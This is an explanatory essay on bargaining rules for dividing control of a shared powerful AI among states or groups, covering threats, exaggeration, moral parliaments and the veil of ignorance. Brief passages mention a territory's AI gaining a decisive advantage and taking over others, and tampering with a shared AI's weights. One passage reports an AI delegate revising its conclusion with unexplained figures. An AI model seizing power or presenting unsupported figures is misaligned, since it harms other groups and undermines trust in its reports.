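Small disagreements about probabilities can add up to very unequal shares. Suppose Alice thinks each of a hundred yes-or-no events is 60% likely, Bob thinks each is 40% likely, and 60 of them happen. Each event that happens multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 1.5, and each one that doesn't divides it by 1.5, so she ends up with 3,325 times Bob's weight. If both had logarithmic utility, their shares of any resources still to be divided would match their weights, and Bob would get 0.03%. Two states could therefore sign a fair and efficient agreement and still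 end up with a nearly winner-takes-all outcome.

Critch's theorem covers only what is efficient when the owners choose the AI's policy, not whether the losing owner will still accept the deal later. If the cake turns out red, Bob hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because he always gave that a 10% chance. But he is about to get nothing, and if he can still switch the robot off, he will demand new terms. Alice can foresee this, so she has little reason to promise him the whole cake if it looks green.

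They could make a smaller bet. Suppose either of them could walk away after seeing the colour and secure something worth 10. They could agree that a coin toss will then decide between giving the winner the whole cake and splitting it. The loser would expect 10 from the toss, so he would have no reason to leave, as long as he has to decide before the coin lands. The winner would expect 25. Before anyone sees the colour, each would expect 23.5, which is less than the 27 from the full bet but more than the 20 from an even split. For states, the equivalent would be a minimum weight for each state. This would reduce efficiency somewhat, but without it a state that kept losing weight would have more and more reason to leave while it still could.

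The theorem also doesn't fix the starting weights, and even an AI that serves only Alice is efficient. Nash's rule or Kalai and Smorodinsky's could select one of the efficient policies. Critch also assumes that each owner knows what the other believes and that neither wants to change their mind in response. The second assumption would be unrealistic if Alice knew that Bob had seen evidence she hadn't.

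### Bargaining rules in model training

Researchers already use these rules for the smaller problem of training one model to serve people who want different things. *TriAlign* (2026), for example, adds a term modelled on Nash's product to a language model's training objective, because maximising the average alone could favour majority groups. In their survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that bargaining and related methods make results fairer and reduce any one group's dominance, but that the outcome depends strongly on the rule the developer chooses.

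Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, trained a language model to plan trips for travellers with conflicting wishes. Developers often train such models using scores from another language model, called a judge, but these scores can be erratic. In one case, a judge's score for a plan rose from 3.5 to 5.5 when the researchers changed only the order in which the plan discussed the travellers. Scores vary partly because a judge scoring a plan as a whole also weights each traveller's wishes, and those weights change each time.

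Zheng and colleagues therefore had the judge rate the plan separately for each traveller, and they fixed the travellers' weights before it rated any plan. Following an idea from Kalai and Smorodinsky, they wanted to give more weight to travellers who gave up more by joining the group instead of taking a trip planned for them alone. Working out everyone's ideal solo trip would have taken a lot of work, so they instead gave more weight to travellers with more numerous and stricter demands.

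They tested the model on 650 new planning tasks. Ordinary training with a single overall score raised the benefit to the group from 6.17 to 6.50 but lowered a fairness score from 48.1 to 46.4. The new method raised both, to 7.07 and 49.8. However, it separated the ratings and also changed the weights, and the researchers did not train a version with equal fixed weights for comparison, so the gain may have little to do with the bargaining idea.

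Han and colleagues applied the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule itself, to a simpler kind of model. They predicted workers' incomes in North Dakota from their ages, using one formula for both white and non-white workers. Age was about ten times as informative for the non-white group. The disagreement point was a formula that predicts the same average income for everyone. A common fairness method, which minimises the largest shortfall from what each group could have had, achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but −74% for white workers, whose predictions became worse than at the disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement.

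This is very different from bargaining between states or firms, because the groups don't negotiate. The developer acts as the arbitrator, measuring each group's utility, choosing the disagreement point and imposing the result. No traveller in the experiment could cancel the trip or book another one, and no group of workers could reject the formula. A state, by contrast, can leave the talks, and what it gets then depends partly on what its rivals do to it.

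### Threats

A party can improve its position by raising its own fallback, as A did with its guaranteed 40 units, or by lowering the other side's. Suppose A announces that it will attack B if the talks fail, even though A would gain nothing by attacking, and that the damage would be as bad for B as 25 units are good. B's utility without a deal falls from 0 to −5, so B gains more from any agreement and will accept a smaller share.

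| Situation | A's share under Nash's rule | A's share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule |
|---|---|---|
| No threat, both fall back to nothing | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| A can guarantee itself 40 units | 80.0 | 77.1 |
| A threatens B with the damage | 81.1 | 69.9 |
| Same threat, but carrying it out would cost A 10 units | 78.7 | 68.1 |

Under Nash's rule, the threat is worth slightly more to A than a guaranteed 40 units. A gains from making it even if carrying it out would leave A much worse off, because A never has to carry it out when B settles. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, A gains about half as much from this particular threat.

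Forethought thinks threats could seriously weaken the case for trade between moral views. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

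Threats that people do carry out could be worse. Many moral views hold that bad things count for more than good ones, or that the worst things take fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for them. On such views, spending a small fraction of resources on carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Overconfident parties may fail to settle in time, and a party with a reputation for following through may not want to back down. Nobody has a good estimate of how often people would carry out threats. Forethought says that it has not studied this deeply and that little public writing exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

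The parties could agree to calculate the disagreement point as if nobody would do anything just to hurt anyone else, so that each party's fallback is what it gets when all of them pursue their own aims. In the example, B's fallback returns to 0 and A's share to 66.7. This removes the advantage gained by threatening harm, but a party that can guarantee itself 40 units still keeps the advantage that gives it. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), a paper on training models with several objectives, uses a similar fallback for technical reasons. The objectives first compete, and the bargaining starts from the result.

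The two are hard to tell apart. If A buys up the chips B needs, it both helps itself and hurts B, and it can always say it wanted the chips. The party with the best threat also has a reason to refuse an agreement to ignore threats, because it would lose a large part of its share, 14.4 units here. Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would last.

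B could instead commit to never giving in. This works if A believes it before making any threat. If A doesn't believe it, or has already committed to attacking, both sides end up worse off than if B had given in.

A third remedy accepts that threats will happen and tries to make them harmless. Someone who hands decisions to an AI agent gives it a *surrogate goal*, something extra to care about that the owner doesn't mind losing. Suppose Alice might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob tells his agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as equally bad. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

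Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could behave like this. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Simply instructing the model worked badly. Further training on examples worked best, and a three-step procedure came close. In that procedure, the model checks whether someone is threatening to burn money, rewrites the scenario with the ordinary threat instead, and answers the new version in a fresh conversation. The procedure also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

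The models were old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and could only give in or refuse. A real target might have many other responses, such as running its own advertisements, and it is often unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The method also requires Alice to believe that the agent cares about the money. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless Bob also makes his agent slightly less likely to give in to the harmful one. The method doesn't change the division itself. A would still get 81.1 units from B, although B would no longer suffer if the talks broke down.

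### Exaggeration

Threats change what would really happen without a deal, but a party can also lie about that outcome or about what it wants. If B falsely claims to have linear values, both rules give it 50 units, up from 33.3 under Nash's and 38.2 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. If A falsely claims it could guarantee itself 40 units without a deal, Nash's rule gives it 80. Lies can also prevent a deal. If A claims it could get 60 units without one and B claims it could get 50, no division of 100 satisfies both, even if each would really get nothing.

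Critch lists misreporting among the unsolved problems of a jointly owned AI. An owner may overstate how well it could do without an agreement to get a higher starting weight, or it may misstate its beliefs. The method for planning trips has a similar weakness. It gives more weight to people with stricter demands, so a traveller could gain influence by inventing some. Inspectors could check some claims about power by counting a country's data centres, but they have no comparable way to check how much its government would value a second galaxy.

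One response is to use less of the information that parties can distort. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for a mediator who knows only each party's favourite outcome and which way it wants the current proposal to move. The mediator adjusts the proposal step by step, giving more weight to parties that are further from their favourite. Claims about how strongly a party feels have no effect. The rule splits the 100 units 50-50, whatever the shape of B's utility.

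Parties could still lie about their favourite outcome. Where the possible outcomes have no natural limit, a party could pull the result its way by naming a more extreme favourite. The rule also ignores fallbacks. If A can guarantee itself 60 units, it will turn down 50, so the rule is better suited to groups that already intend to cooperate than to rivals who can leave.

Another response is to make lying expensive. Under a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves scheme, each party pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose A says one policy for a shared AI is worth 60 to it, and B says a different policy is worth 50. The scheme chooses A's policy and charges A 50. If the policy were really worth only 40 to A, claiming 60 would make A pay 50 for it, so A does best by telling the truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to use such payments when several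 parties train one model. It also reports that methods that discourage strategic feedback tend to produce a worse model.

The payments need a currency that both sides value, which may be hard to find when the prize is control of nearly everything. A's payment also can't go to B, because B would then gain by overstating its loss. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that the difficulty is general, arising even between one buyer and one seller who keep their valuations private. If neither can be sure that a trade would benefit both, no voluntary scheme can both reward honesty and ensure that every worthwhile trade happens, unless an outsider puts in money. Two great powers dividing the future would have no such outsider, so they would have to accept either some dishonesty or the loss of some deals that would benefit both.

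## How does a moral parliament decide?

The moral parliament is a procedure for one person who is unsure which moral view is correct. The person imagines delegates for each view, who bargain and vote, and then does what they decide. The same procedure might direct an AI that several groups share, but some of its features work only because the delegates are imaginary. Unlike real parties to a bargain, imaginary delegates cannot lie about what they want or walk out.

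### From beliefs to a vote

Suppose Nadia inherits a valley. She thinks there is a 45% chance that human welfare matters most, in which case she should build cheap housing there. She thinks there is a 35% chance that wild nature matters most and she should make the valley a reserve, and a 20% chance that she should restore its ruined monastery. She could also build a small village beside the monastery and leave most of the land wild. On each of these three moral views, the best option is worth 1, the other two views' best options are worth 0, and this mixed plan is worth 0.6.

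*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) turned Bostrom's idea into a procedure she could follow. She first gives each view seats in proportion to how probable she finds it, so a parliament of 100 has 45 housing delegates, 35 nature delegates and 20 heritage delegates. The delegates then negotiate. They can propose new options, agree to back a compromise, or trade votes on one question for votes on another. Finally, each delegate casts a single vote.

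Under plurality voting, the option with the most votes wins. If all the delegates voted for their favourites, Nadia would build housing, which 55 of them consider worthless. Delegates for a view with 51 seats would never have to negotiate. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 45% of the votes has a 45% chance of winning.

With no deal, the housing delegates expect 0.45 from this lottery, the nature delegates 0.35 and the heritage delegates 0.20. All of them would rather have the mixed plan, which is worth 0.6 to each. Since every vote changes the odds, even a large bloc gains by winning over a small one. If the housing delegates had 80 seats and the other two blocs had 10 each, the housing delegates would expect 0.8 and would reject the mixed plan. The three blocs could still agree to a 55% chance of housing and a 45% chance of the mixed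 plan, which would be worth 0.82 to the housing delegates and 0.27 to each of the others, up from 0.1.

These deals work only if the delegates keep them. The table shows what each bloc expects in the original parliament if one bloc votes for its own favourite while the others back the mixed plan.

| How the delegates vote | Housing (45) | Nature (35) | Heritage (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vote for their own favourites | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
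| All vote for the mixed plan | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Only housing breaks the deal | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Only nature breaks the deal | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Only heritage breaks the deal | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

Every bloc gains by breaking the deal, whatever the others do, but if all of them break it, they return to the lottery. The heritage delegates could also refuse to join. The other two blocs would then get 0.48 each by backing the mixed plan without them, which is still better than returning to the full lottery. Nadia can avoid both problems by imagining delegates who negotiate in good faith and keep their word.

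Nadia can also avoid the lottery's main drawback, that it will sometimes pick an option almost every delegate opposes. Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates bargain as if a lottery will follow, while the person actually chooses the option with the most votes. Here, the delegates all vote for the mixed plan and Nadia carries it out. Newberry and Ord point out that members of a real parliament would see through this trick.

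In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. Her parliament has 40 delegates who care only about human welfare and favour the pork pie. Another 30 also care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 hold that eating pork is always wrong. If she followed the most probable view, she would eat the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would eat linguine with clams, which 50 delegates from two of the groups accept. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. This is their judgement about how the talks would go, since they give no numbers for how much each delegate cares.

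### Replacing the vote with a bargain

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) replaces the vote with Nash's rule, raising each view's gain to the power of its probability before multiplying. This gives a definite answer where imagined negotiations might not. The result is also the same whether Nadia counts one nature view at 35% or two identical ones at 20% and 15%, because the exponents add up.

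The rule needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Two states that fail to agree will face some actual outcome, but moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no fact about what would happen if their talks broke down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates. One gives every view the worst result it could get from the available options. Another is a lottery in which each view has its own probability of dictating the choice. A third is a fixed outcome, such as doing nothing.

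In Nadia's case, doing nothing might leave an untended valley worth 0.5 to the nature delegates and 0 to the others, and the choice would then matter a good deal.

| Disagreement point | Value to housing, nature and heritage | What the weighted Nash rule selects |
|---|---|---|
| Worst result for each view | 0, 0, 0 | The mixed plan |
| Lottery between the views | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | The mixed plan with a 99% chance, housing with 1% |
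| Doing nothing | 0, 0.5, 0 | The mixed plan with an 81% chance, the reserve with 19% |

Some disagreement points even let a view with very little weight decide the outcome. Suppose a view with 99% of the weight prefers one of two options, and a view with 1% prefers the other. For the 1% view, a breakdown in bargaining is no worse than losing. For the 99% view, a breakdown is worse than losing by more than 99 times the difference between winning and losing. The rule then selects the option that the 1% view prefers, because avoiding a breakdown matters far more to the 99% view than which option is chosen.

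A view on which all outcomes are equally good causes a different failure. Its gain is always zero, so the product is zero for every option and the rule can't rank them. Greaves's slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, list this as an open problem and suggest that it may mark a real difference between bargaining and moral uncertainty. Indifferent people would leave the negotiation, but someone who gives such a view some credence still has to choose.

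### Which decisions go together

What a moral parliament decides also depends on how many choices the delegates consider at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal weight to utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours funding the extinction work. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to homeless people.

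If the delegates take both questions together, each side gives way on the question it cares less about. Jenny lets the two die and funds the extinction work, which scores +9 on both views, on a scale from −10 to +10. If they take the questions separately, neither side has anything to offer, and under the Nash rule Jenny tosses a coin for each. This gives her a one-in-four chance of killing someone and funding the homeless, which scores −9 on both views. Averaged over the four possible results, deciding separately scores 0 on each view.

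Separate votes can also produce a cycle. Suppose three equal blocs of delegates rank options A, B and C. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, so a person who follows the majority on each pair never reaches a stable choice.

Bundling every decision of a lifetime would solve these problems, but nobody could work out what the parliament would choose. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to decide when to convene it. Kaczmarek and colleagues, defending their own bargaining theory, propose more specifically that a person's options at any moment are the plans she is able to decide on then. Jenny can easily keep four combinations in mind, so on this view she should consider them together. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open exactly what counts as being able to decide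 on a plan, and a capable AI might be able to compare far more combinations than any person.

Larger bundles create another problem, because delegates can trade away their influence over situations they consider unimportant. Suppose Nadia gives some weight to a view on which her choices matter enormously if the universe is infinite and hardly at all if it is finite. That view's delegates would trade all their votes in the finite case for extra votes in the infinite one. If Nadia then learned that the universe was finite, this imaginary trade would require her to ignore a view she still found plausible.

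### How it differs from maximising expected moral value

The best-known alternative treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. For each option, Nadia multiplies its value on each view by that view's probability and adds up the results. If all three views use the same scale, housing scores 0.45, the reserve 0.35, the monastery 0.20 and the mixed plan 0.60. She chooses the mixed plan, as the parliament does.

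The methods give different results if the stakes are much higher on one view than on the others. Suppose that, on the nature view, losing a wild valley is ten times as serious as anything at stake on the other views. The reserve then scores 3.5 and the mixed plan 2.49, so expected value favours the reserve. The parliament still chooses the mixed plan, because the nature delegates have 35 seats however high they say the stakes are.

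This protects Nadia from very improbable views under which almost everything is at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman who is nearly certain that insects can't suffer. About 10 billion billion insects are alive at any time, so even her tiny doubt makes their possible suffering outweigh everything else in expected value, and she devotes almost all her time and money to them. Expected value also requires a common scale for different theories, which may not exist. There is no obvious way to compare how wrong it is to break an absolute rule with how bad it is to lose some happiness.

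But ignoring the stakes can look callous. Suppose someone is 90% sure that eating meat is fine and slightly better than not eating it, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. If she maximises expected value, she should probably refrain, since she would give up so little. Under the bargaining version, with only these two options, she should eat meat with a probability of 90%, as Greaves shows. The bargaining version can take into account that one question matters more than another on a given view, as in Jenny's case, but only when both questions are part of the same bargain.

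Newberry and Ord also argue that maximising expected value tends to favour extreme options, and that a parliament can reach compromises this method would never recommend. Their voting rule supports this argument less than they suggest. Suppose two views have equal weight and a compromise is worth 0.45 to each. Maximising expected value would never select the compromise, but delegates who expect 0.5 from the lottery would also reject it. In Nadia's case, both methods favour the mixed plan as long as no view has more than 60% of the weight.

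Beyond that point, the bargaining version treats minorities better. If the housing view had 80% and the other two 10% each, a parliament maximizing expected value would choose housing outright. Under the weighted Nash rule, starting from the worst result for each view, it would choose a coin toss between housing and the mixed plan. Likewise, a donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals would divide her money under the Nash rule, but if she maximized expected value, she would send all of it to one cause unless further donations did less and less good.

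Under the Nash rule, using a weighted coin to decide where all the money goes is just as good as splitting it, but most people who want to split their donations would not be satisfied with the coin. The appeal of splitting therefore supports bargaining less than it may seem to. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior in 2019. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question whether bargaining is better than a form of expected value that puts all theories on a similar scale.

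### Giving each view its own budget

Instead of seats, Nadia could give each view a share of her resources. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explored this idea, and *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) developed it into a theory modelled on a marketplace. A view with a probability of 35% receives 35% of the resources, and its representative may spend them or trade with the others.

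In one example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is 60% confident in a moral theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40% confident in a theory that reverses this. If the two theories share a scale, she maximises expected value by giving her whole fortune to deworming. Under the budget approach, she divides it 60 to 40, because neither theory's representative would gain from a trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues say large donors already do something similar, citing Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that divided its money among several worldviews.

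Separate spending can also be wasteful. Suppose Jane is torn between a view on which creating happy people is very good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If each representative spent half of Jane's savings, one would pay for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both agree that malaria nets do some good. Suppose each representative values spending everything on their own favourite project at 10, on the opposing project at −10, and on nets at 3. Separate spending is then worth 0 to both, so they agree to buy nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's rule to choose among such trades, with separate spending as the disagreement point. This gives them a principled starting point, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt lacked.

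Choices that nobody can divide are harder. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket and letting them make deals before the draw. They imagine a flooded quarry with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. The rescuer can block one shaft, which saves all the animals in it but drowns those in the other, or block neither, in which case 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. One view counts every animal equally and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. A coin toss between the shafts is worth 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives accept it. (Kaczmarek and colleagues' own table gives 16 and 8, which leads to the same choice.)

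When no deal is possible, the parliament decides by lottery. Someone who is 10% confident that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers would push him with a probability of 10%. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. The philosophers' alternative is to choose the option most likely to win the lottery, which gives the 10% view no influence on that choice.

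For Nadia, budgets and lottery tickets can lead to the same result. If each view's satisfaction is proportional to the land it controls, dividing the valley 45-35-20 gives the representatives satisfaction levels of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and they all agree to the mixed plan. If satisfaction grows with the square root of their share, they get about 0.67, 0.59 and 0.45, and the housing representative would refuse to put the whole valley into the mixed plan. So when returns diminish, representatives with budgets have less need to compromise than those with lottery tickets.

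### Two experiments with AI

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built simple AI agents that divided their confidence between utilitarianism and a rule-based morality. The agents moved around a small grid and learned by trial and error. In one task, a trolley was heading towards a group of people. An agent could let it continue, divert it towards two other people, or push a large man in front of it.

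The utilitarian theory counted every person harmed, so it ranked pushing the man highest. The rule-based theory counted only harm the agent caused, so it scored pushing him at −4, diverting the trolley at −1 and doing nothing at 0. Diverting the trolley was an obvious compromise. With ten people on the track, for example, both theories would score it above a coin toss between pushing and doing nothing. The utilitarian theory would score diverting at −2 and the toss at an average of −5.5, while the rule-based theory would score them at −1 and −2.

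Under a method that Ecoffet and Lehman call Nash voting, the agent almost never chose the compromise. Each theory had a budget of votes and learned to spend it to best serve its own aims. The theory with more weight could win by putting all its votes behind its preferred option, so it had no reason to compromise. The agent did sometimes divert the trolley when the theories had trained without knowing which opponent they would face. When one budget had to cover two trolley problems, the theories also learned to save some votes if little was at stake in the first.

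Despite its name, Nash voting involves no bargaining. The theories couldn't make promises, and the option with the most votes won outright. The experiment therefore doesn't test Nash's bargaining rule or proportional chances voting, under which both theories would have had reason to accept the compromise. It does suggest that dividing votes in proportion to belief isn't enough to produce a compromise.

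Another method, variance voting, easily found the compromise when the theories had similar weights. It puts the theories' scores on a similar scale and adds them up, so it is a form of expected value and also involves no negotiation. However, it was sensitive to options that no theory favored. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a button that would harm a huge number of people, the agent never pressed it but became more likely to do nothing about the trolley. Opposing the button used up more of the utilitarian theory's influence, which left less for the decision about the trolley.

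Language models can act as delegates who argue in words. In *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025), OpenAI's o3 model played six panel members with different ethical outlooks, who debated how to allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. They gave opening statements and rebuttals, then voted by secret ballot on four fixed policies. Zohny then ran the debate again, replacing a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a legal adviser and a Kantian, who judged policies by strict moral duties.

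Both panels voted 4 to 2 for the same policy, but with different coalitions. The policy ranked patients by their chances of survival, broke ties with a weighted lottery, and prohibited taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. The nurse and the consequentialist voted to allow such transfers in the first debate but joined the majority in the second, while the virtue ethicist left the majority for a stricter policy without a lottery. According to the recorded votes, three of the four continuing members changed sides, although Zohny says in the summary that all four did.

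Zohny ran each panel only once, and language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some members might have changed their votes even if the panel had stayed the same. The members also couldn't trade votes or put their own amendments to a vote. Some suggested detailed improvements, which a parliament with real bargaining might have adopted.

The consequentialist's change of mind matters for anyone who wants AI delegates. It first calculated that allowing transfers would save the most lives. In the second debate it added estimates of the harm from lawsuits and lost public trust, which reversed its conclusion. A good delegate should take account of consequences it had overlooked, but Zohny found no clear explanation of where the new figures came from. A group relying on such a delegate would need to know whether the delegate had learned something or just given in to the other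 side.

### From one person to many groups

The simplest way to apply a parliament to groups is to keep the arithmetic and change what the weights mean. Nadia's 45% was her confidence that the housing view is correct. For groups, a view's weight could instead be the share of people who hold it, or the share of power its supporters control. Ecoffet and Lehman mention that a designer could set an agent's weights by surveying the people it affects. If 45% of those people held the housing view, the AI would behave like one whose designer is 45% sure of it.

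The reasons for the weights are different, however. If Nadia becomes convinced that heritage doesn't matter, she can remove its delegates without wronging anyone. She can't do the same to a fifth of a population because she thinks they are mistaken. Weights based on numbers treat people equally, while weights based on power make it more likely that the strong will take part. (Who should count at all is a separate question.)

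The disagreement point is also no longer a choice, because it is whatever would actually happen if the groups failed to agree on how to run an AI. Real members can also make threats and exaggerate, which Nadia's imaginary delegates do only if she imagines it.

Real delegates would also know how the final decision works. With an open plurality vote and seats of 45, 35 and 20, any two blocs have a majority, so the smallest is as useful a partner as the largest. No two blocs would abandon the mixed plan in this case, because their best alternative is a coin toss between their favourites, worth only 0.5 to each. If the mixed plan were worth 0.4, two blocs would prefer the coin toss and leave the third with nothing.

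A real lottery would protect the third bloc, since nobody could take away its 20% chance. But if the bargaining failed, a winner-takes-all draw would decide whose values direct the AI, and the losers might well refuse to accept the result. A lottery is more useful as an unattractive default that pushes everyone towards a deal, but this works only if the groups believe the lottery would really take place.

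### One shared AI or separate territories

Groups could apply these ideas by building one AI with a parliament inside it, or by dividing the world's resources into territories and letting each group's own AI run its part. The second arrangement resembles separate budgets. In principle, both could produce the same outcome, because a parliament could vote to divide the resources and the owners of territories could sign contracts for joint projects. If deals were effortless to make and keep, groups would cooperate wherever it helped them and act separately elsewhere. In practice, it matters which arrangement they start from and what happens when something goes wrong.

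A shared AI is better suited than divided territory to values that concern the whole world. Someone who thinks factory farming is an atrocity will not be satisfied just to have none in her own territory. In Tomasik's race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, the joint plan was worth about 60 to each side, whereas dividing the land in half would be worth about 50 if each side cared equally about every hectare. Forethought's example of blended galaxies, where the same resources served two sets of values at once, similarly supports a joint plan.

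Some decisions also need one answer for everyone. If one territory lets its AI design dangerous pathogens, the others bear the risk. Rules about who may build a more powerful AI raise the same problem. A parliament can decide such questions in a single vote, and it can bundle them with other issues so that each group concedes on those it cares about least.

The main argument for territories is that they could limit the damage if the AI or the agreement fails. If a shared AI misunderstands its instructions, or someone secretly tampers with its weights, every group loses, whereas with separate AIs the damage may stay in one territory. People can also compare how the territories turn out and perhaps move between them. A group that predicts badly still keeps its land, while an owner of Critch's jointly owned AI could lose nearly all its influence.

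Territories also leave groups less to argue about from day to day. A shared AI must keep estimating how much each group cares about each decision, which gives every group a reason to exaggerate. Once the groups have agreed on borders, each group's share stays the same whatever it says about its preferences. Territories suit groups whose aims can't be combined, such as believers who worship different gods, and groups with diminishing returns to resources, which may get most of what they want from a modest share.

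Borders alone do not protect anyone, though, because if one territory's AI improves much faster than the rest, its owner might gain a decisive strategic advantage and take over the other territories. Groups could keep separate territories and leave only cross-border questions, including limits on how powerful each AI may become, to a common parliament. Each group would then run most of its own affairs, but the parliament would need enough power to stop the strongest territory, and whoever gained control of the parliament could threaten all the other groups.

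## What changes when people choose without knowing their own position?

Real delegates in a moral parliament would know which group they represent, so they would argue for rules that suit it. To avoid this problem, the philosopher John Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people should choose their society's rules from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which position they will occupy under those rules. As Gabriel and McKee point out in *How can we build human values into AI?* (2023), a friend who cuts a birthday cake without knowing which slice will be hers has a reason to cut it evenly.

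According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, people choosing behind Rawls's veil of ignorance know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences, but not their own characteristics, circumstances or idea of a good life. Someone choosing an AI's values this way would first have to set aside her own.

### Harsanyi's answer and Rawls's

Suppose a powerful AI will serve four equally large groups, and people must choose one of three rules for it without knowing which group they belong to. The table shows each group's wellbeing under each rule.

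| Rule for the AI | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 100 | 60 | 36 | 4 | 50 |
| Guarantee everyone at least 20 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 45 |
| Help the worst-off | 30 | 30 | 28 | 24 | 28 |

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that the choosers should maximise their expected utility. If each has an equal chance of landing in any group, her expected wellbeing is the average, so she picks the rule that maximises the total. Rawls's choosers instead follow the *maximin* rule and pick the option whose worst outcome is best. They choose to help the worst-off, because nobody then gets less than 24.

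Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about probabilities. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would have no objective grounds for assuming equal chances, and without odds they can't calculate an average. But a chooser using Harsanyi's method would need very pessimistic odds to reach Rawls's answer. If she is equally likely to be in any of the other three groups, she should maximise the total while her chance of being in group 4 is below 43%, prefer the guaranteed minimum between 43% and 86%, and choose to help the worst-off only above 86%.

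Harsanyi objected that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Under maximin, for example, a rule that gave every group 25 units would beat all three rules in the table. Compared with the guaranteed minimum, it would give group 4 another 5 units and leave group 1 with 55 fewer. Harsanyi's method can also be unattractive, since it would take group 4's last 4 units if that gave group 1 more than 4.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi made a technical mistake. Rawls withheld the odds of ending up in each position to express autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi assumed equal odds to express an ideal of impersonality, which adds everyone's utility into one sum. If Moehler is right, rival groups can't use the veil of ignorance to avoid moral disagreement altogether, because they would first have to agree on what it hides.

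The philosopher Lara Buchak defends an intermediate view that gives more weight to people who are worse off. If the weights run from 40% for the worst-off group to 10% for the best-off, the guaranteed minimum scores 35, compared with 34.4 for maximising the total and 27 for helping the worst-off. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* objects that her defence still relies on a version of Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances.

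The choice also depends on what the numbers measure. If they are amounts of resources, and each person's utility is the logarithm of the amount they get, Harsanyi's choosers would pick the guaranteed minimum, because it gives the highest product of the amounts and therefore the highest average logarithm. Nash's bargaining rule would also pick it if every group would get nothing without a deal.

Rawls didn't intend maximin for every decision. His principles put equal basic liberties first and apply to society's main institutions. As *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes, scholars disagree about whether private companies count among these institutions, so the principles may not apply directly to a company that sets an AI's values.

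### Three ways to find principles for AI

Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, brought these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the main task is to find fair ways to choose principles while people continue to disagree, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even someone who had found the true theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else, and building it into a powerful AI anyway would impose it on people who reject it. A person who uses a moral parliament to weigh theories on her own has the same problem, because she would still have to convince others of the probabilities she assigns them.

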